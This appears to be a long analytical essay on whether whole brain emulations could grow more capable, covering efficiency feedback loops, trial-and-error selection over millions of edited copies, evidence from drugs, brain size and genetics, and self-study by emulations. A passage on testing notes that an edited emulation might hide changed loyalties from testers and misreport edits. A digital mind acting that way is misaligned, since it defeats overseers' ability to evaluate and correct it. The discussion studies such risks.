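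One of Thorstad's own examples falls on the fast side of that line. Moore's law is the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. He reports that the research needed to keep this up rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated. Emulator software may be quite different from chips, and nobody has measured $b$ for it. But to establish that the loop would slow down, we would need to know how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, not just that they are.

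Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits are more damaging. If engineers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a program's running time but not the rest, the program can never become more than ten times faster. For large brain simulations, the part that is hard to speed up may be moving data, as it was in the Fudan University simulation. Ye's queue shows that clever design can reduce data movement too, but only up to a point. Thorstad also notes that most forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has, because transistors are approaching the size of atoms.

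Hanson's forecast implies that $b$ is high at first and then falls towards zero, which seems the most plausible version of the loop. Savings would come in a burst, perhaps a very large one if the first emulation carried a lot of needless detail, and then nearly stop. Testing would probably stretch the burst to months or years, instead of the days in the table. Even so, a computer that had run one emulated engineer could end up running thousands.

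### Thousands of the same engineer

Those thousands would be no cleverer than the first. Shulman's efficiency $e$ counts emulated researchers and treats them as equally able. He wrote that such a large workforce should improve both "efficiency and capabilities", but nothing in his equation makes anyone more capable. To include quality, one would need another factor, $q$, for how much research each emulation gets done in a year compared with the original engineer:

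$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)\,q(s)$$

If the opacity argument is right, $q$ stays close to 1 however much research the emulations do. The loop still makes emulations cheaper and more numerous.

If research improves quality even modestly, the effect could be large. Suppose $q$ grows as $s^c$. Growth then accelerates when $b + c$ is greater than 1. With $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.6$, neither kind of improvement could sustain accelerating growth alone, but together they could. So diminishing returns to efficiency gains would not rule out accelerating growth if emulations could also be made to think better.

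Extra computing power may be a poor substitute for better thinking. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The survey covers particular computer programs, and a large organisation of emulated people might make better use of the hardware. But the survey is still a reason not to assume that making emulations a thousand times cheaper to run would let them work out anything like a thousand times as much.

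Yudkowsky's objection still partly applies here. A project that can alter an emulation, run the altered copy and detect subtle damage already has most of the equipment it would need to search for improvements. But it lacks a standard of success. An engineer who simplifies a neuron model can compare the result with the original and reject it if the two differ too much. An emulation that thinks better than the original must differ from it, and she cannot tell from the comparison whether a difference is an improvement or the beginning of a breakdown.

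## How far could trial and error on copies go?

An engineer can test whether an altered emulation thinks better by giving it difficult problems whose answers she can check. If it does better than the original, she can keep the change even if she doesn't know why it worked. Changing an emulation without a theory of the effect, testing the result and keeping whatever helps is called blind modification. If this works well enough, premise 2 of the opacity argument is false, because engineers could improve an emulation's thinking without understanding it.

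### Shulman's programme

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) contains the fullest proposal. It discusses groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the good of the group. Such a group could improve itself as follows.

1. Copy one emulation thousands or millions of times.
2. Train the copies in different ways, or alter their software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes.
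3. Test how well each copy performs.
4. Build the template for the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest to free their hardware.
5. Repeat with the new template.

Shulman expected most of the software changes to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. His plan requires deleting the failed copies, because they would otherwise occupy hardware needed for the next round. A separate problem is whether the copies would agree to be deleted.

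He also suggested saving an emulation when she is rested and absorbed in her work, then starting a fresh copy from that state for each short task. He thought this might multiply her output severalfold. But it would only let her work at her current best all day, so it doesn't count against the opacity argument.

Salamon argued that "if evolution can try variations, so can we". Evolution shows that blind modification can produce intelligence. But evolution varies genes, and each new set of genes grows a new brain, whereas a scan captures a brain that has already grown. Engineers could mimic a gene that changes how adult cells respond to a signal. To mimic a gene that acts in the embryo, they would have to simulate the growth of a brain, which emulating a scanned brain does not require.

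Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists "editability" among the advantages of digital minds, in a passage that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. His examples are adding neurons to a particular area of the cortex and making neurons more or less excitable, both of which would be far harder to try in a living brain.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, thinks emulations may be harder to modify than designed AI, which might even read its own design documents, but he still considers mass experiments on copies an option for both. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is less encouraging. It lists side-by-side trials of small changes as a benefit of emulation, but warns that researchers would still have to discover what makes an emulated brain smarter.

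### A hundred settings or 260 trillion

An engineer could make a whole area of the cortex more excitable by changing one number. She could probably list about a hundred global settings like this, such as how strongly each chemical transmitter acts or how quickly synapses change during learning. She could also try to adjust the synapses individually, but there are at least 260 trillion of them.

How many trials she needs depends on how many settings she is adjusting. In the simplest evolution strategy, written (1+1), a program starts with one parent, makes a child by changing all the parent's settings slightly at random, and tests the child. If the child does better, it becomes the new parent. The program makes larger changes after successes and smaller ones after failures.

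Suppose there are $d$ settings, all equally important, and the parent is at a distance $R$ from the best combination. A random step of length $s$ mostly goes sideways, because only one of the $d$ directions leads straight to the goal. A fairly lucky step makes progress of about $s/\sqrt{d}$ in that direction, while its sideways part takes the child about $s^2/2R$ further away. The net progress is

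$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{d}} - \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

which is largest when $s = R/\sqrt{d}$, and then equals $R/2d$. With 100 settings, a good step therefore covers half of one per cent of the remaining distance, and about 140 such steps would halve it. With 260 trillion settings, halving the distance takes hundreds of trillions of steps.

*Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (Morinaga, 2021) proves that each trial shrinks the distance to the best settings by a factor on the order of $\exp(-L/\mathrm{Tr}(H))$. Here $H$ describes how sharply performance falls as the settings move away from their best values, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of that sharpness over all directions, and $L$ is the sharpness in the least sensitive direction. If performance is equally sensitive to all $d$ settings, the factor becomes $\exp(-1/d)$, which agrees with the rough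 calculation.

The number of trials needed depends on how many settings affect performance, so an engineer can vary settings that have no effect along with the others without slowing the search. Differences in sensitivity can slow it further, because a step small enough for the most sensitive settings makes little progress on the rest. But *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) shows that this slowdown can disappear when only a few settings are very sensitive.

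With many copies, engineers would not have to work one child at a time. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained artificial neural networks by testing many altered copies at once and combining the results:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's settings, $\epsilon_i$ is the random change to copy $i$, and $F_i$ is that copy's score. $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the final step. The rule moves the template towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. It needs only the scores, so it works even if nobody understands the network.

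Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 parallel workers to teach a simulated human figure to walk in under ten minutes. They also matched a standard training method on most of the Atari games they tried, but needed three to ten times as much playing experience.

In some of the games, they also found that random changes tended to produce networks that chose the same action whatever was on the screen, so the scores gave little indication of which changes helped. The team solved this by redesigning the network to respond more strongly to small changes in the picture. The problem could be worse in an emulated brain, because engineers would have to work with the brain's existing design, at least at first.

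Salimans and colleagues argue that a large network need not be harder to improve than a small one. For example, if a simple model predicts a number from a list of measurements, giving it every measurement twice, with a separate weight each time, doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder. Similarly, a brain may have far fewer independent ways of adjusting its synapses that matter than it has synapses.

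Nobody knows how many parts of a brain matter separately. If most synapses do, a million copies dividing the work perfectly would still need hundreds of millions of rounds of trials. Hopfield networks give some reason for pessimism too, because their memories share the same connections, so a random change to all the connections disturbs every memory at once.

Global settings, which apply across the whole brain, are the obvious place to start, but evolution has probably worked on them already. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify every synapse, so evolution had to act through general rules for how cells grow and behave. A search over a hundred such settings might be quick but find very little.

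### Picking the best of a million

How much a round of selection achieves depends on the edits and the tests as well as the number of copies. In an invented example, we measure ability in points, with the original emulation at zero. Suppose the effects of random edits follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. Most edits then do serious damage, as Shulman expected, and only about one in 32,000 improves ability.

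If a project makes $n$ edited copies and picks the one with the best test score, its average real effect is

$$-4 + r\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is how far the largest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve lies above the mean, on average, and $r$ is the correlation between test scores and real ability. No exact formula exists for $m_n$, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for samples of up to a hundred million:

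$$m_n \approx \left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4$$

The logarithm of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. The table uses this formula for 1,000 copies. For the other rows, it uses the values that DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculated numerically in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*.

| Copies | $m_n$ | Winner's effect, perfect test | Winner's effect, test correlating 0.8 with ability | Perfect test, but edits average −3 |
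|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.76 | −1.41 | +0.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | −0.15 | −0.92 | +0.85 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | +0.86 | −0.11 | +1.86 |
| 1 billion | 6.09 | +2.09 | +0.87 | +3.09 |

Even with a perfect test, the best of 1,000 copies averages about −0.8, and there is a 97 per cent chance that none improves on the unedited original, in which case the project would keep the original. A million copies would include about 32 improvements, and the best of them would average about +0.9. If engineers then made emulations run on a thousandth of the computing power, they could test a billion copies on the same hardware, but the best copy would average only 1.2 points higher.

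Suppose a test correlates 0.8 with real ability. On these figures, the top scorer among a million copies would on average score about 2.1 points above the original but be 0.1 points worse in real ability. In such a large group, much of the winner's lead comes from test errors in its favour. If the project used that copy as the next template and every later round went the same way, test scores would rise by about 20 points in ten rounds while real ability fell by one point.

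Removing the luck from test results takes fairly little extra testing. If errors are independent from one test to the next, giving the best 1,000 of the project's million copies three more tests each would raise the final winner's average from −0.1 to about +0.5, with 0.3 per cent more testing. Testing four million copies once each would raise it only to +0.1.

A project that only wants an improvement can use the top-scoring copy even if another copy has more ability. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that the top scorer among a million candidates will almost never be the most able, even with a correlation of 0.95 between score and ability. But the top scorer's average ability still rises with the number of candidates.

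Better-chosen edits help more than extra copies. If the average edit did three points of damage instead of four, every result in the perfect-test column would improve by one point. A project with a million copies would need about 240 million to gain that point by adding copies alone.

Engineers can sometimes choose gentler edits without understanding the brain, for example by making the edits smaller. If ability changes smoothly with the settings, halving an edit halves the spread of its effects but cuts the average damage to a quarter. The mean effect becomes −1 and the spread 0.5, so the best of 1,000 copies averages +0.6 instead of −0.8. But smaller effects are harder to measure. If engineers ran the original imperfect test once per copy, the top-scoring copy would average −0.1.

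Engineers could also design an edit to have no effect at first. To add a neuron to the cortex, for example, an engineer could copy an existing neuron with all its incoming connections, then halve the strength of the outgoing connections from both. In a simple model, the cells downstream would receive the same signals as before. Small differences between the two neurons would then allow the brain to learn to use the extra one. The engineer would need to understand the neuron model, which is part of the emulator program, but not what the neuron contributes to thought.

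Keeping only the best copy also discards most of the information from the tests. The rule used by Salimans and colleagues includes the scores of the failures, which helps a lot when there are few settings. Suppose ability is a smooth hill in 100 equally important global settings, with the same typical damage and spread as before. The top of the hill would be about six points above the original. The project could use the scores of 1,000 copies to estimate which direction is uphill, accurately enough to gain most of those six points, even though nearly all of the copies were worse than the original. If there were 260 trillion settings and all of them mattered, 1,000 scores would give almost no guidance.

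### Rare edits decide the outcome

All these results assume that the effects of edits follow a bell curve, and there is no evidence that they do. The result for a million copies depends on the few most extreme edits, so a small change in the curve's tail would change that result a lot.

For example, suppose one edit in 10,000 comes from a group whose effects average +1. A project with a million copies would try about 100 of these edits, and the best of those would have an effect of about +3.5 on average, four times the earlier gain. A project with 1,000 copies would have only a one in ten chance of trying even one.

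DasGupta and colleagues also treat the Cauchy distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but produces extreme values far more often. Its typical best result grows in proportion to the number of draws, so a thousand times as many copies would give a best result about a thousand times as large. Intelligence seems unlikely to behave like this. At the other extreme, if human brains are at a local maximum, no small edit would improve them, however many copies were tried.

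Engineers could estimate the average damage and its spread quite accurately from a pilot study of 1,000 edited copies. But they would learn almost nothing about edits that occur once in 100,000, so they would have to run the large experiment to find out whether it was worthwhile.

### What the testers could miss

Repeating a test does not help if the test leaves out something important. A change that made an emulation quick and overconfident might raise her score on short puzzles every time but make her a worse engineer.

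Good engineers also need judgement about which projects to abandon and which results to distrust, and it may take years to find out whether they were right. Testers could avoid some of this delay by giving an emulation real decisions that people faced after her scan, since the testers would know the outcomes and she would not. But the number of such cases is limited, and after enough rounds of selection on the same ones, the copies chosen would be those that happened to suit these cases rather than those with better judgement.

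Narrow tests can also favour narrow improvements. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that the random changes that most improved a language model at one task tended to make it worse at others, though *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) attributes most of their method's gains to varied answers and voting. An emulated mathematician whose social sense had suffered might win every round of maths tests, and the damage might go unnoticed until she had to work with colleagues.

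Some abilities take time to show. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, researchers partly understand what happens in a neuron in under a second, but know little about the processes longer than about five seconds that thinking also needs. Testing whether everything works end to end would be extremely expensive.

A project could save money by testing all its copies for an hour and only the best few for a year, but this would eliminate changes that take longer to help. For example, extra neurons might make a copy clumsy for the first month and much better at learning afterwards, and she would fail the one-hour test.

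Illness is even harder to detect, because running more copies does not reveal it any sooner. In people, schizophrenia usually appears in late adolescence or early adulthood, often after an ordinary childhood. If an edit slowly upset the balance of brain activity and caused a breakdown in the tenth subjective year, a thousand copies run for one year each would all look healthy. Because the copies would share the same brain and edit, they would also be much weaker evidence of safety than a thousand different patients. Sotala acknowledges that changes could cause unseen long-term problems and proposes intensive tests over an extended period. Each round of trial and error would then take at least as long as those tests.

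An edit may also change what an emulation wants. Salamon warned that once people start editing brains, they "can become inhuman fast". Sotala gives the example of an emulation that removes its stress about friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they will always be alive. It may then not want to undo the change, and it would describe the edit as a success, so testers could not rely on its report.

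Emulations do have some advantages over human patients here. Shulman suggested exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Testers could put fresh copies of the same emulation through the same temptation a thousand times, and none would remember the earlier attempts. An emulation that knew her survival depended on the results would have reason to hide a change in her loyalties, but she could not easily tell which situations were staged. But her brain data would be opaque, so the testers could watch every neuron and still not know what she intended.

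Competition could make people less careful. Shulman thought that if some changes raised productivity but also increased the risk of insanity or altered values, competitive pressure could force their widespread adoption. A company that spent a subjective decade checking each edit might lose its market to one that spent a week.

Finally, an improvement may work in only one brain. Shulman expected some successful changes to depend on peculiarities of the subject. This is almost certain for changes to individual synapses, because no synapse in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in another's. A project could still make a million copies of an improved engineer, but if it also needed a better chemist, it would have to repeat the whole search on a chemist's brain. Changes to global settings would be more likely to work in other brains, since different people's brains use the same transmitters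 and have broadly the same areas.

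## Are there improvements to the human brain within easy reach?

Testing changes on a million copies of an emulated brain achieves nothing if no small change makes a brain think better. People have been looking for such changes for decades, using drugs, electrodes and, in animals, altered genes. Natural selection has been changing brains for far longer and may already have made the easy improvements.

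### Why evolution may have got there first

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask why, if a proposed enhancement would be an improvement, we have not already evolved to be that way. They point out that even medicine often does harm, although a doctor only has to find what has broken and repair it. Someone who wants to improve a healthy brain has to do better than evolution did.

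How much this should worry an engineer depends on the change she has in mind. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the standard formulas for how a helpful mutation spreads. Suppose it raises its carriers' fitness, roughly the number of surviving children they can expect, by a fraction $s$ in a population of $N$. Then

$$P(\text{it spreads to everyone}) \approx 2s, \qquad \text{time to spread} \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s} \text{ generations}$$

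A mutation that raised fitness by 3 per cent would die out 94 times in 100. If it survived, it would take 875 generations to spread through half a million people.

The mutation also has to occur. Suppose our ancestors had a breeding population of about 10,000, and each letter of their DNA had a one in 100 million chance of changing per generation. One particular letter would then change to another particular letter about once in 15,000 generations. If each such mutation had a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, it would take about 250,000 generations for one to do so. That is six million years, or roughly the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But if any of a thousand different mutations would have the same effect, the wait falls to about 250 generations.

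Evolution has probably tuned the brain's global settings well, because many different mutations can adjust a setting such as how excitable neurons are. It is much more likely to have missed improvements that depend on one particular mutation, or on several that are useless separately.

### What is different for an emulation

Bostrom and Sandberg leave room for enhancements that evolution hasn't already made. Such an enhancement might be possible because the trade-offs have changed since our ancestors' time, because we want something other than what evolution selected for, or because evolution had no way of producing the change. All three reasons seem to apply to emulations, though less strongly than they first appear to.

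The trade-offs have changed most obviously for energy. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in a newborn. For people who often went hungry, a slightly better brain may not have been worth the extra food. Babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have loosened both limits, so Bostrom and Sandberg think a little more brain growth before birth or in infancy might now be beneficial.

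Large biological brains may be limited by the food they require, the size of the skull and the constraints of birth. The passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reprints adds cooling, development time and slow nerve signals. None of these limits need apply to an emulation. If a company gave its emulated engineer a tenth more neurons, with the usual number of connections each, she would need about a tenth more computing power, which is very little compared with what efficiency gains might save.

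However, this only explains why evolution might have stopped adding neurons even if more would have helped, without showing that more would have helped. Sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours, so neither food nor skull size prevents a mammal from growing a much larger brain, and a larger brain is not enough by itself for greater intelligence.

Some trade-offs would also remain in software. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) update the argument in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. They are happy to burn more calories for mental energy but are wary of drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy. An engineer who switched off an emulation's need for sleep might gain eight hours of work a day and later find that the emulation could no longer form lasting memories.

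They also suggest trading some abilities for others. Our ancestors had to notice movement at the edge of their vision, whereas an office worker has to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. People might therefore benefit from handling abstract symbols better, even if that left less cortex for smell, finding landmarks or detecting motion. An emulation at a virtual desk could give up more of these abilities than a person could. But somebody would have to know how to turn a patch of cortex that handles smells into one that handles algebra, and an opaque system doesn't provide that kind of knowledge.

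Evolution selected human brains for leaving descendants, whereas a company would want an emulation to do good engineering. Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann, whom many consider the cleverest person who ever lived, had only one child. Boredom, jealousy and envy of other people's status may have helped our ancestors reproduce, and an emulation might concentrate better with less of them. But much of the benefit would be more hours of good work from the same mind rather than better thinking.

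Intelligence and memory are harder cases, because they presumably helped our ancestors too. Bostrom and colleagues say that anyone who proposes to improve such a trait should be able to name the drawback that kept the improvement from evolving. If nobody can think of one, the improvement may still have a hidden drawback, perhaps one that appears only after a long delay. Their example is the "Doogie" mice, which researchers engineered to have better memories. The mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

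Finally, evolution could not make some changes, such as growing a silicon chip inside a brain. It can also get stuck at a local maximum. The appendix may be an example. People might be healthier without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so evolution cannot get rid of it gradually.

Emulation would remove some of these restrictions. A mutation often affects several organs, or affects the young and the old differently. One variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E reduces diarrhoea in childhood but raises the risk of Alzheimer's later. An engineer could change one area of an emulation's cortex, for one stage of life, and leave everything else alone. She could also wire the emulation directly to a calculator, though the gain might be small, since people already have calculators and would save only the time it takes to type.

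Bostrom and colleagues expect human engineers to escape the places where evolution got stuck because engineers can plan. They can start from the result they want, work out all the changes it needs, and make them together. Blind modification in small steps would get stuck in the same places. So this exception mostly helps people who already understand the brain.

Bostrom and colleagues also caution that a good answer to their question removes only one reason to expect an enhancement to fail. The enhancement may still fail, and experiments are needed to find out whether any change to a healthy brain improves thinking.

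### What drugs do for healthy people

Some drugs spread through the whole brain and change how strongly certain transmitters act. Taking one is the closest thing we have to editing one of an emulation's global settings. If such edits could easily make people cleverer, we might expect some existing drug to have done so.

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of three drugs that students and office workers take to think better. The participants were healthy, had slept normally, and were mostly in their twenties. The table gives effects in standard deviations of people's scores. The last column converts each effect into the rank that an average person on the drug would reach among 100 people who had taken a placebo.

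| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Largest effect on a single ability | Rank after the overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.28, updating working memory | 55th |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 24 | 0.21 | 0.43, recall | 58th |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | None found | None found | 50th |

On an IQ test, 0.12 standard deviations would be just under two points and 0.21 about three. The true effects may be smaller, because more than twenty other studies were left out for lack of usable figures, and researchers tend to report disappointing results less fully. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a separate double-blind trial that gave healthy people Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts. The trial was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but found none on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and self-control.

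Most of these studies use simple tasks, such as remembering a list or pressing a button at the right moment. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a task closer to an engineer's work. They asked people to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items they could without going over a weight limit. Methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil all made people try harder, as measured by the time and number of steps they took, but their knapsacks were worth less than on placebo.

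This experiment had only 40 participants, according to the British Psychological Society's *Smart drugs aren't so smart after all* (2023). It suggests that the drugs' effect depends on how well people perform without them. Good Morning America reports that people in the top quarter on placebo, measured by value gained per move, often fell into the bottom quarter on methylphenidate, while some below-average people improved. Part of this must be luck, since people who do best on one day are likely to do a bit worse on another. Still, the drugs didn't improve the best performers' results.

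That matters a great deal for emulations because a company can already reach the top of the human range by scanning talented people, so raising an average engineer to that level would gain it little. To go further, the company would need edits that improve on the best brains available, but nearly all the evidence on drugs concerns ordinary people.

The largest effects come from restoring mental performance that someone has lost. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a meta-analysis of sleep-deprived military personnel, found that caffeine improved complex thinking by 0.54 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.93), more than twice the overall effect of methylphenidate on rested people. But an emulation can start each task from a well-rested copy, so it would have no lost performance to restore.

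Electrical stimulation through the scalp has not done much better. It makes the neurons near an electrode slightly more or less excitable, which is a crude version of an edit Bostrom suggests trying on emulations. Reported gains in healthy adults tend to be small and inconsistent between studies.

I think global edits might still work despite this evidence. Chemists can only use molecules that reach the brain and don't poison the rest of the body, and the current from an electrode spreads over a wide area. But an emulator program could change one type of receptor in one layer of the cortex. Still, the evidence from drugs fits the view that evolution has already tuned the settings that are easiest to adjust.

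### Larger brains

If extra neurons made people cleverer, people with larger brains should tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and they do, but not by much. Bostrom and Sandberg gave a correlation of about 0.33 in 2008, and Bostrom and colleagues gave about 0.4 in 2021. More recent pooled estimates from larger samples are lower, at around 0.24.

With a correlation of 0.3, differences in brain size would account for 9 per cent of the variation in IQ scores. Somebody whose brain was one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly a tenth more volume, would score four or five points higher on average. Some of that difference may not be due to brain size, because good nutrition and freedom from parasites in childhood could increase both, as Yudkowsky points out.

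If size explains the whole difference, though, and the trend continues in a straight line, an emulation with 50 per cent more neurons would gain more than 20 points. That would be a real quality gain for someone who started among the cleverest people alive, but nobody has data from that far outside the normal range. Yudkowsky observes that a brain 25 per cent larger than average cannot be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have one. Von Neumann achieved far more than twice as much as an average scientist of his time, but his brain was nowhere near twice as large.

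A more basic problem with applying these figures to emulations is that the people in the studies grew up with their larger brains. Their extra neurons formed connections while the rest of the brain was doing so, and took part in everything those people learned. A company that added neurons to an emulated adult cortex would be adding them to a brain that had already organised itself.

Splitting existing neurons into pairs, as in the last section, would do no harm at first. But the surrounding circuits would have to reorganise to use the extra neurons, and adults' brains are generally worse at this than children's. Engineers could perhaps make the synapses change as easily as a child's, but this could overwrite skills that the emulation spent thirty years acquiring.

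Animal research doesn't settle the matter either. Researchers who have transplanted neurons into adult brains have mostly tried to replace cells lost to injury or illnesses such as Parkinson's disease, rather than to enlarge a healthy cortex.

The alternative is to grow a larger brain in software from the start. The evidence on brain size would then be relevant, and so would the fact that food and birth limit brain size less than they once did. But the engineers would need to simulate how a brain develops, and the result would be a new person who still had to grow up, not an improved copy of their engineer.

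### Genes, and cleverer mice

Genetics gives the best reason to think that minds could go beyond the human range. Studies of more than a million people have found over a thousand genetic variants associated with how long people stay in education, each typically linked to a difference of no more than a few weeks. Intelligence also appears to be influenced by a very large number of variants that each have a tiny effect.

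Nobody has all of the helpful genetic variants. Suppose there are 1,000 of them with equal effects, and half of all copies of each gene are the helpful version. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so an average person has 1,000 helpful copies out of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. A person with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above average, and the cleverest of eight billion people would be about six above. The effects would surely stop adding up long before 45, but they might well continue past six, in which case the cleverest people so far are nowhere near the limit.

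It is much less clear that a company could use this to improve an emulation. Many of the variants probably act while the brain is growing, which is too early to help a scanned adult. Their effects are also small. An edit worth a fraction of an IQ point would be too small to detect with almost any test, so a project would have to find hundreds of improvements without being able to measure most of them individually.

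Single genes with large effects would be far more convenient, but the promising candidates have tended to disappoint. Bostrom and colleagues mention evidence that new variants of two genes involved in brain development arose about 37,000 and 5,800 years ago and then spread quickly. They think recent variants like these, which have not yet had time to reach everyone, are good places to look for enhancements. But other researchers looked for higher intelligence in people with either variant and found no sign of it.

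Researchers have had more success with mice. They created one strain, the Doogie mice, by adding extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor that helps synapses strengthen. In 2013, a team at the University of Rochester transplanted immature human glial cells, which support neurons and influence their signals, into newborn mice. The cells spread through the animals' brains, and as adults the mice learned several tasks faster than ordinary mice.

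These experiments are some evidence against premise 2 of the opacity argument, because they show that a simple change can improve learning in a mammal even when the people who make it cannot explain how mice think. They give less reason to expect improvements beyond human ability. The Rochester team gave mice human glia, which an emulated engineer would already have, so the same transplant would not help her. Both changes also took effect while the brain was still developing. And a laboratory mouse, which has plenty of food and no predators, can survive side effects that would have been fatal in the wild. So can an emulation, but the Doogie mice were also more sensitive to pain, which suggests that an edit for better memory may have other effects.

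### The argument from our ancestors

Yudkowsky thinks human evolution shows that better brains are fairly easy to reach from existing ones. He reasons that a species should end up dividing its energy so that a little more would do about as much good in the brain as in, say, the immune system. Suppose a mutation then lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If further thinking is of little use, or if extra neurons add little to it, the brain should shrink and the body should spend the savings elsewhere.

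Our ancestors' brains grew to between three and four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better brain design kept making extra neurons more worthwhile, and that the benefits of extra thinking continued to justify the resources it used. He also sees no sign that progress slowed. The change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, the later stage should have taken far longer.

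Evolution did this by blind trial and error, and very inefficiently. There have been about 240,000 generations in the last six million years, so fewer than 300 mutations that each gave a 3 per cent reproductive advantage could have spread one after another, though many others could have spread at the same time. A company could give a helpful change to every copy of an emulation overnight. If a few hundred successive steps were enough to get from an ape's mind to ours, a few hundred more might bring large improvements.

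The main objection is that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time. As our ancestors came to depend more on tools, language and outwitting each other, the cleverer ones would have gained a larger advantage. This growing pressure could have kept progress going at the same pace even as improvements became harder to find. Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure grew, perhaps by a lot, but replies that a mutation still has to bring a reasonable advantage of its own, or it will almost always die out. So the improvements cannot have become tiny, unless small differences in intelligence brought unusually large rewards. He allows that this could have happened if, for example, everyone preferred the cleverest available mate.

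I find the reply only partly convincing. It sets a minimum for how much each successful mutation helped its carriers to reproduce, not for how much it improved their thinking. Among people who compete mainly with each other, being slightly cleverer than the neighbours may greatly improve the chances of reproducing. Also, once language let people pass on what they knew, their achievements grew enormously without any change in their brains, so the gap between a chimpanzee's tools and a moon landing is weak evidence of how much better an individual human brain is.

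Yudkowsky's account of the last few hundred thousand years is the part most relevant to emulations, and it is less favourable to his case. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Many people today have larger heads than average, and their mothers survived the birth. He concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution. Either extra neurons had stopped improving people's thinking much, or better thinking had stopped adding much to the number of their children. If extra neurons had stopped helping, a company would have to reorganise its engineer's brain before more of them would help her. An emulation with a larger brain could still gain a lot if the second explanation is right. We cannot tell from the fossils which it was.

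## Could emulations work out how their own brains function?

Premise 3 of the opacity argument is that understanding of the brain comes slowly. That has been true so far, but neuroscientists have had to study living tissue, where they can record only a small share of the cells. An emulated engineer runs on a computer, so she could open her own files, but reading them may not show her how she thinks.

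An emulated person could read the emulator program, but would understand the data describing their own brain no better than anyone else would. People recognise a friend's face without knowing how they do it. An accurate emulation would be just as ignorant, because if it could sense its own synapses, it would no longer be an accurate copy.

Emulations would have an advantage in studying their own brains because they could experiment on each other. Shulman made this point in 2008, in a challenge to Hanson that Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted. In his example, a million fast copies would have emulations that "can be experimented upon to precisely understand the workings of human minds". He wanted to use this knowledge to build a new AI by hand, but emulations could also use it to change themselves. It is doubtful, though, that the experiments would give them a precise understanding.

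### The ten seconds before a good idea

Suppose the engineer is looking at a circuit diagram and notices a fault. The project saved her state ten seconds earlier, and she wants to know which of her neurons made her notice it.

She can load the saved copy and run the same ten seconds again. If the program reuses the same images and random numbers, every neuron will fire exactly when it did before. She can therefore watch any cell she likes without storing every neuron's activity, which would take about 11 terabytes a second even at one bit per neuron per millisecond. Then she can rerun the ten seconds with one change.

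The change might be to silence a group of neurons. But brains are probably chaotic, so almost any change could make the copy miss the fault by chance. She therefore first has to run the unaltered copy many times, with different random noise each time. If it notices the fault 60 per cent of the time, and silencing some group lowers that to 50 per cent, about 400 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the drop.

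The table shows how long the search would take with a million copies running at human speed, if each experiment consists of 400 runs of ten seconds.

| What she silences | Experiments | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each group of 10,000 neighbouring neurons | 8.6 million | 10 hours |
| Each single neuron | 86 billion | 11 years |
| Each pair of groups | 37 trillion | 4,700 years |
| Each pair of neurons | 3.7 × 10^21 | 470 billion years |

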